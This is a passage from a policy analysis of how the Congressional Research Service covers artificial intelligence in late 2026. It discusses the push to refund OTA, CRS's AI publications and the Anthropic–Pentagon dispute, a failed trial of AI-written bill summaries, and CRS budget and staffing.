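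The bill specifies no funding, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could also restart OTA just by funding it. On November 19 a group of organizations and experts asked congressional leaders for $20 million to do that, possibly in the spending bill due in December. Graves and Schuman both signed the letter, published as the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026). Six years earlier they had proposed leaving most of OTA's mission with GAO, but they and the other signers now argued that the "culture, focus, and mission" of GAO and CRS would prevent either from doing OTA's work.

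## CRS's work on artificial intelligence and its present resources

CRS was already publishing a good deal about artificial intelligence (AI) when the campaign for OTA revived in late 2026. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of its products as of November 20, has 75 entries: 27 two-page In Focus papers, 19 full-length reports, 13 videos, eight short legal notes, seven short notes on current events and an infographic.

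### What CRS publishes on AI

CRS describes the entries as focusing primarily on AI, though they include a report on robocalls and another on the whole federal research budget. One of the 19 reports is just a directory of CRS's data center experts. But CRS also left out products that discuss AI only briefly, and no public list could include the confidential memoranda, briefings and consultations it gives to members and committees. Its director, Karen Donfried, told the Committee on House Administration on June 25, 2026, "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," in an exchange the committee published. Those private answers may well contain CRS's most pointed analysis of AI.

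CRS's public list has 13 entries under general technology and regulation, 12 under defense and national security, and 10 under infrastructure, mostly on data centers and the electricity and water they use. Smaller groups of entries cover finance, health care, jobs, elections, patents and the right to control the use of one's voice and likeness. Lawyers wrote the papers on copyright, and economists wrote those on AI investment. This division of work is more or less what Daniel Mulhollan promised when he broke up the science division and spread its staff around CRS. But the specialists have mostly published separately, whereas an OTA study of AI would have tried to put the economics, law and engineering in one document and work out how they affect each other.

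CRS also depends on a few people for much of this work. Laurie Harris, who coordinates CRS's directory of AI experts, is a named author of 11 entries. Kelley Sayler, who covers military technology, has eight, and Ling Zhu, who covers computing infrastructure, has seven. Counting joint papers once, the three are named on 24 of the 75 entries, and they may have contributed to more, because CRS shortens some author lists. If CRS assigned Harris to a single study for a year, it would likely lose most of its general coverage of AI.

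Few entries cover the dangers of the most advanced AI systems. Todd Kuiken's report on AI in the biological sciences is the only full-length report with "safety" in its title. CRS has also published short papers on biosecurity, on cyberattacks by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), and on whether antitrust law lets companies cooperate on safety.

### What three of the products offer a lawmaker

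The broadest report on the list is *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which Harris wrote for CRS. It is about 17,000 words long, longer than the reports NAPA classifies as medium-length but probably shorter than a technology assessment. Harris begins with the problem of defining AI in a law, since a narrow definition may soon be out of date and a broad one may leave companies unsure whether the law covers them. Harris then reviews legislation. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, and nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. None gave the government broad power to regulate AI. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 bills in 2025 alone.

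Harris compares this record with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk and puts heavier duties on the riskier ones, and with China's rules for particular technologies. Britain, like the United States, had so far been cautious about regulating. Congress could rely on agencies' existing powers, create new ones that apply across industries, require developers to be more open, pay for research and education, or work with other governments on common rules. Harris sets out the arguments for and against regulation and, as is usual at CRS, doesn't choose between them.

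The report draws its evidence from laws, agency memoranda, international standards, counts of state bills and other people's research. Harris cites an academic analysis, for example, rather than a CRS comparison of models, as the source for the American lead over China. Harris also writes that technical challenges remain in making AI systems follow human goals, and that researchers are still looking for reliable solutions that work at scale. The report quotes a Stanford center's warning that governments can't wait for perfect information if they want to avoid "existential or unacceptable risk." It also describes a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, that would have made developers test the largest models before releasing them.

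A lawmaker would learn from these passages that some experts fear catastrophic harm, and what one state legislature tried to do about it. This helps more with following the debate than with deciding who is right. To decide, the lawmaker would need to know how the leading models performed in tests, how much the tests could have missed, and whether the developers' safeguards worked.

GAO's procedure, with its interviews and expert panel, is better suited to those questions. Talking to outsiders probably matters more for AI than for energy storage, because AI companies know a lot about their models that they haven't published. A panel could tell Congress which fears are well supported by evidence and which are mostly speculation. But a committee already drafting a bill would probably get more from Harris's survey of existing laws, and it wouldn't have to wait months for GAO to assemble a team.

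By late 2026 Harris's report was almost a year and a half old, and CRS has dealt with later events mainly in short papers. One of them, by Chris Jaikaran and colleagues, explains Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on June 2, 2026. According to MeriTalk (2026), developers of the most advanced models can choose under the order to share them with the government up to 30 days before public release, so that officials can assess the risks to national security and cybersecurity. Congressional staff need a plain explanation soon after such an order comes out. In the longer run, Congress would gain more from knowing what the assessments found. A committee could authorize CRS to demand the results from the agencies, though secrecy might make them hard to get and CRS would need people who could interpret them.

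Another In Focus, by Harris and colleagues, covers the government's disputes with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." Anthropic objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the technology wasn't reliable enough for either. The president told agencies to stop using the company, the defense secretary designated it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. By the summer of 2026, a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic at a preliminary stage, while an appeals court in Washington had refused to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. In a separate dispute in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, then lifted the order on June 30.

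CRS had published a version of the paper covering this by July 31. MeriTalk reports that the paper gives Congress three main options: investigate the Pentagon's use of its powers, pass laws on sensitive uses of AI, or wait for the courts. CRS warned that limiting Anthropic's ability to develop advanced models could reduce competition, and cited trade groups, academics and former defense officials who thought the government's actions would discourage investment. For evidence about the models themselves, it cited Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems and had found "vulnerabilities in every system" it examined.

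Anthropic's original objection was technical. It concerned whether an AI model is reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person's approval, a question much like the one OTA faced over the missile shield. Nothing in MeriTalk's account suggests that CRS tried to answer it. CRS told Congress who was involved in the dispute, what the relevant law was and what members could do next. A member who wanted to know if Anthropic was right about the technology would have had to ask someone else, or ask CRS in confidence, with no assurance that any of its analysts knew.

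### The bill-summary trial

CRS has also tried using AI in its own work, most notably to write the bill summaries on Congress.gov. *Mix and Match*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article on Donfried's testimony, reports that twelve analysts write these summaries and that thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. Legis1 counts more than 15,000 bills introduced in the current Congress by June 2026, or over 1,250 per analyst.

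Robert Newlen, then the interim director, told a House subcommittee in March 2024 that CRS was developing five AI models to help summarize bills (Bloomberg Law, *AI Models to Help Summarize Bills Being Developed in Congress*, 2024). He hoped to have them working soon so that staff could spend more time on analysis. Two years later, Donfried told the House Administration Committee that CRS had tried six models on about 1,000 bills and that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards (FedScoop, *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met*, 2026).

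CRS employees judged 3,000 summaries for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Six models could have produced 6,000 summaries of 1,000 bills, so employees apparently reviewed an average of three per bill. Fewer than 90 of the 3,000 were good enough to publish. Donfried explained that a proper summary has to cover how a bill would change existing law as well as what the bill contains. A model that sees only the bill could be expected to fail often, because many bills consist largely of instructions to strike or insert words in existing statutes. It isn't publicly known whether CRS also gave the models those statutes.

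First Branch Forecast complains that Donfried said little about the method except that CRS had used free versions of popular products. She didn't name the models or describe the instructions CRS gave them. FedScoop's account of the hearing reports two years of testing, but First Branch Forecast places the tests in fiscal 2024, which ended that September. The fiscal 2024 date seems more likely because First Branch Forecast cites Donfried's written testimony for it, and it fits what Newlen said at the time.

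If so, the trial is a poor guide to what AI could do by the time of the hearing, and a worse one to what it can do in late 2026. Models had improved enormously by the hearing, and paid versions are generally more capable than free ones. Neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 existed when CRS ran its tests. The measure was also strict, because a summary with one bad sentence failed just as one that was wrong throughout did. An analyst might still have saved time by correcting the summary with one bad sentence. To find out whether AI drafts save time, CRS would have to time its analysts with and without them and compare the quality of the published work.

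Some members nevertheless applied the result to AI in general. Representative Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, said it showed that policymakers couldn't have "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Donfried advised another member to bring constituents' questions to CRS because she wasn't confident that AI models could produce accurate analysis. A test of how well 2024 models summarized bills is weak evidence for that advice, though she may be right to be careful.

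Members' offices were already using AI to summarize legislation without waiting for CRS. *Chairman Steil Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, from the Committee on House Administration, mentions that Representative Keith Self's staff had built an AI tool to summarize new bills. The day before the hearing, Representative Anna Paulina Luna had to explain why the summary of one of her amendments contained the words "Claude responded." If CRS can't summarize a bill in time, many offices will have a chatbot do it, so the choice is often between an imperfect AI summary that a CRS analyst has checked and one that nobody has checked.

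CRS now wants to use AI for separate steps in summarizing bills rather than for whole summaries. For instance, a program could identify bills about to reach the floor so that analysts can summarize them first. Donfried's written testimony listed seven such uses, but most would need money for a new AI platform in fiscal 2027. CRS was already using AI to write code for graphics and to sort public comments on proposed regulations into those for and against. It also has a language-processing program, in development since 2011, that finds similar passages in different bills. First Branch Forecast praises the program and says that Congress and the public could see little of how it worked until June 2026.

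For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CRS and the Library's technology office planned to test ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. Legis1 reports that the evaluation will last 12 months. By then, the companies will probably have replaced the versions that CRS tested first. CRS could reduce this problem by keeping its 1,000 bills and the employees' ratings as a permanent test and using it on every important new model. CRS would also have to publish its method for others to rely on the results.

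Confidentiality is a harder obstacle. CRS can't put a member's private request into a free chatbot, so the tools in the first trial would have been useless for much of its work even if they had been accurate. CRS would need a closed system, which costs more.

In a letter to the committee before the hearing, AGI, an outside group that wants CRS to modernize, asked for faster analysis and more usable data while still protecting confidential work (AGI 2026). Some of the delay is unrelated to AI. According to First Branch Forecast, CRS sometimes waits for the Government Publishing Office to issue a bill even when a committee has already posted the text, which can delay its work by hours to weeks. The Congressional Budget Office starts from whatever official copy it can find. If CRS did the same, it could save time without a new AI model or a larger budget.

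### Staff and money

CRS had about 596 staff in June 2026 and spent 94 percent of its budget on personnel, according to Citizen Portal's *CRS seeks $3.5 million to modernize tools and use AI* (2026). Citizen Portal used AI to summarize the hearing, so the figures need some caution, but the staff total is close to the roughly 600 CRS had in 2018. CRS therefore seems to have stopped shrinking, without recovering the positions it lost earlier. Legis1 puts the number of policy analysts and attorneys at about 400.

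Congress gave CRS $136.1 million for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). CRS had $60.1 million in 1995, and prices have roughly doubled since then, so most of the growth is inflation. If 94 percent goes to personnel, CRS has about $8 million left for everything else, including databases, software, equipment and outside experts.

For fiscal 2027 CRS asked for $140.1 million. Citizen Portal reports that the request included $3.5 million for AI, data analysis and other new tools. Of this, $1.6 million a year would go toward five permanent data scientists and AI developers and a more specialized model that could handle confidential information. The Library of Congress separately wanted $5.4 million for a secure AI platform, on which CRS might eventually train a model with legislative data. The five new employees would mainly build tools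 for CRS's existing staff, which might free some analysts' time, but the request wouldn't directly give Congress more people to study AI policy. The coalition that wrote to congressional leaders in November wanted $20 million for OTA, about five times the whole increase CRS requested.

In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $139.7 million for CRS, only $350,000 less than the request. The committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the increase at $3.6 million. That would be enough for the five posts if CRS could spend it freely, but a 2 percent pay raise for existing staff would take about $2.5 million of it. First Branch Forecast thought CRS would have trouble getting the extra money for the posts.

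The same House bill would cut GAO's funding by about a quarter, to $611.9 million. The cut could also affect CRS, because NAPA's advice to leave technology assessment to GAO assumed that GAO would be growing. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12. That draft would give GAO $860 million, nearly 6 percent more than in fiscal 2026, according to *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (Heller, 2026). The Senate committee had not formally debated or voted on any of its spending bills that year because its members couldn't agree on overall totals.

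Neither version had become law by early December, and CRS was operating on temporary funding due to expire on December 11. Appropriators hoped to finish some of the bills by then and extend temporary funding for the rest into the next Congress. An extension would normally hold CRS near its 2026 budget and delay the new posts, possibly until well into the year when it planned to test the five AI tools.
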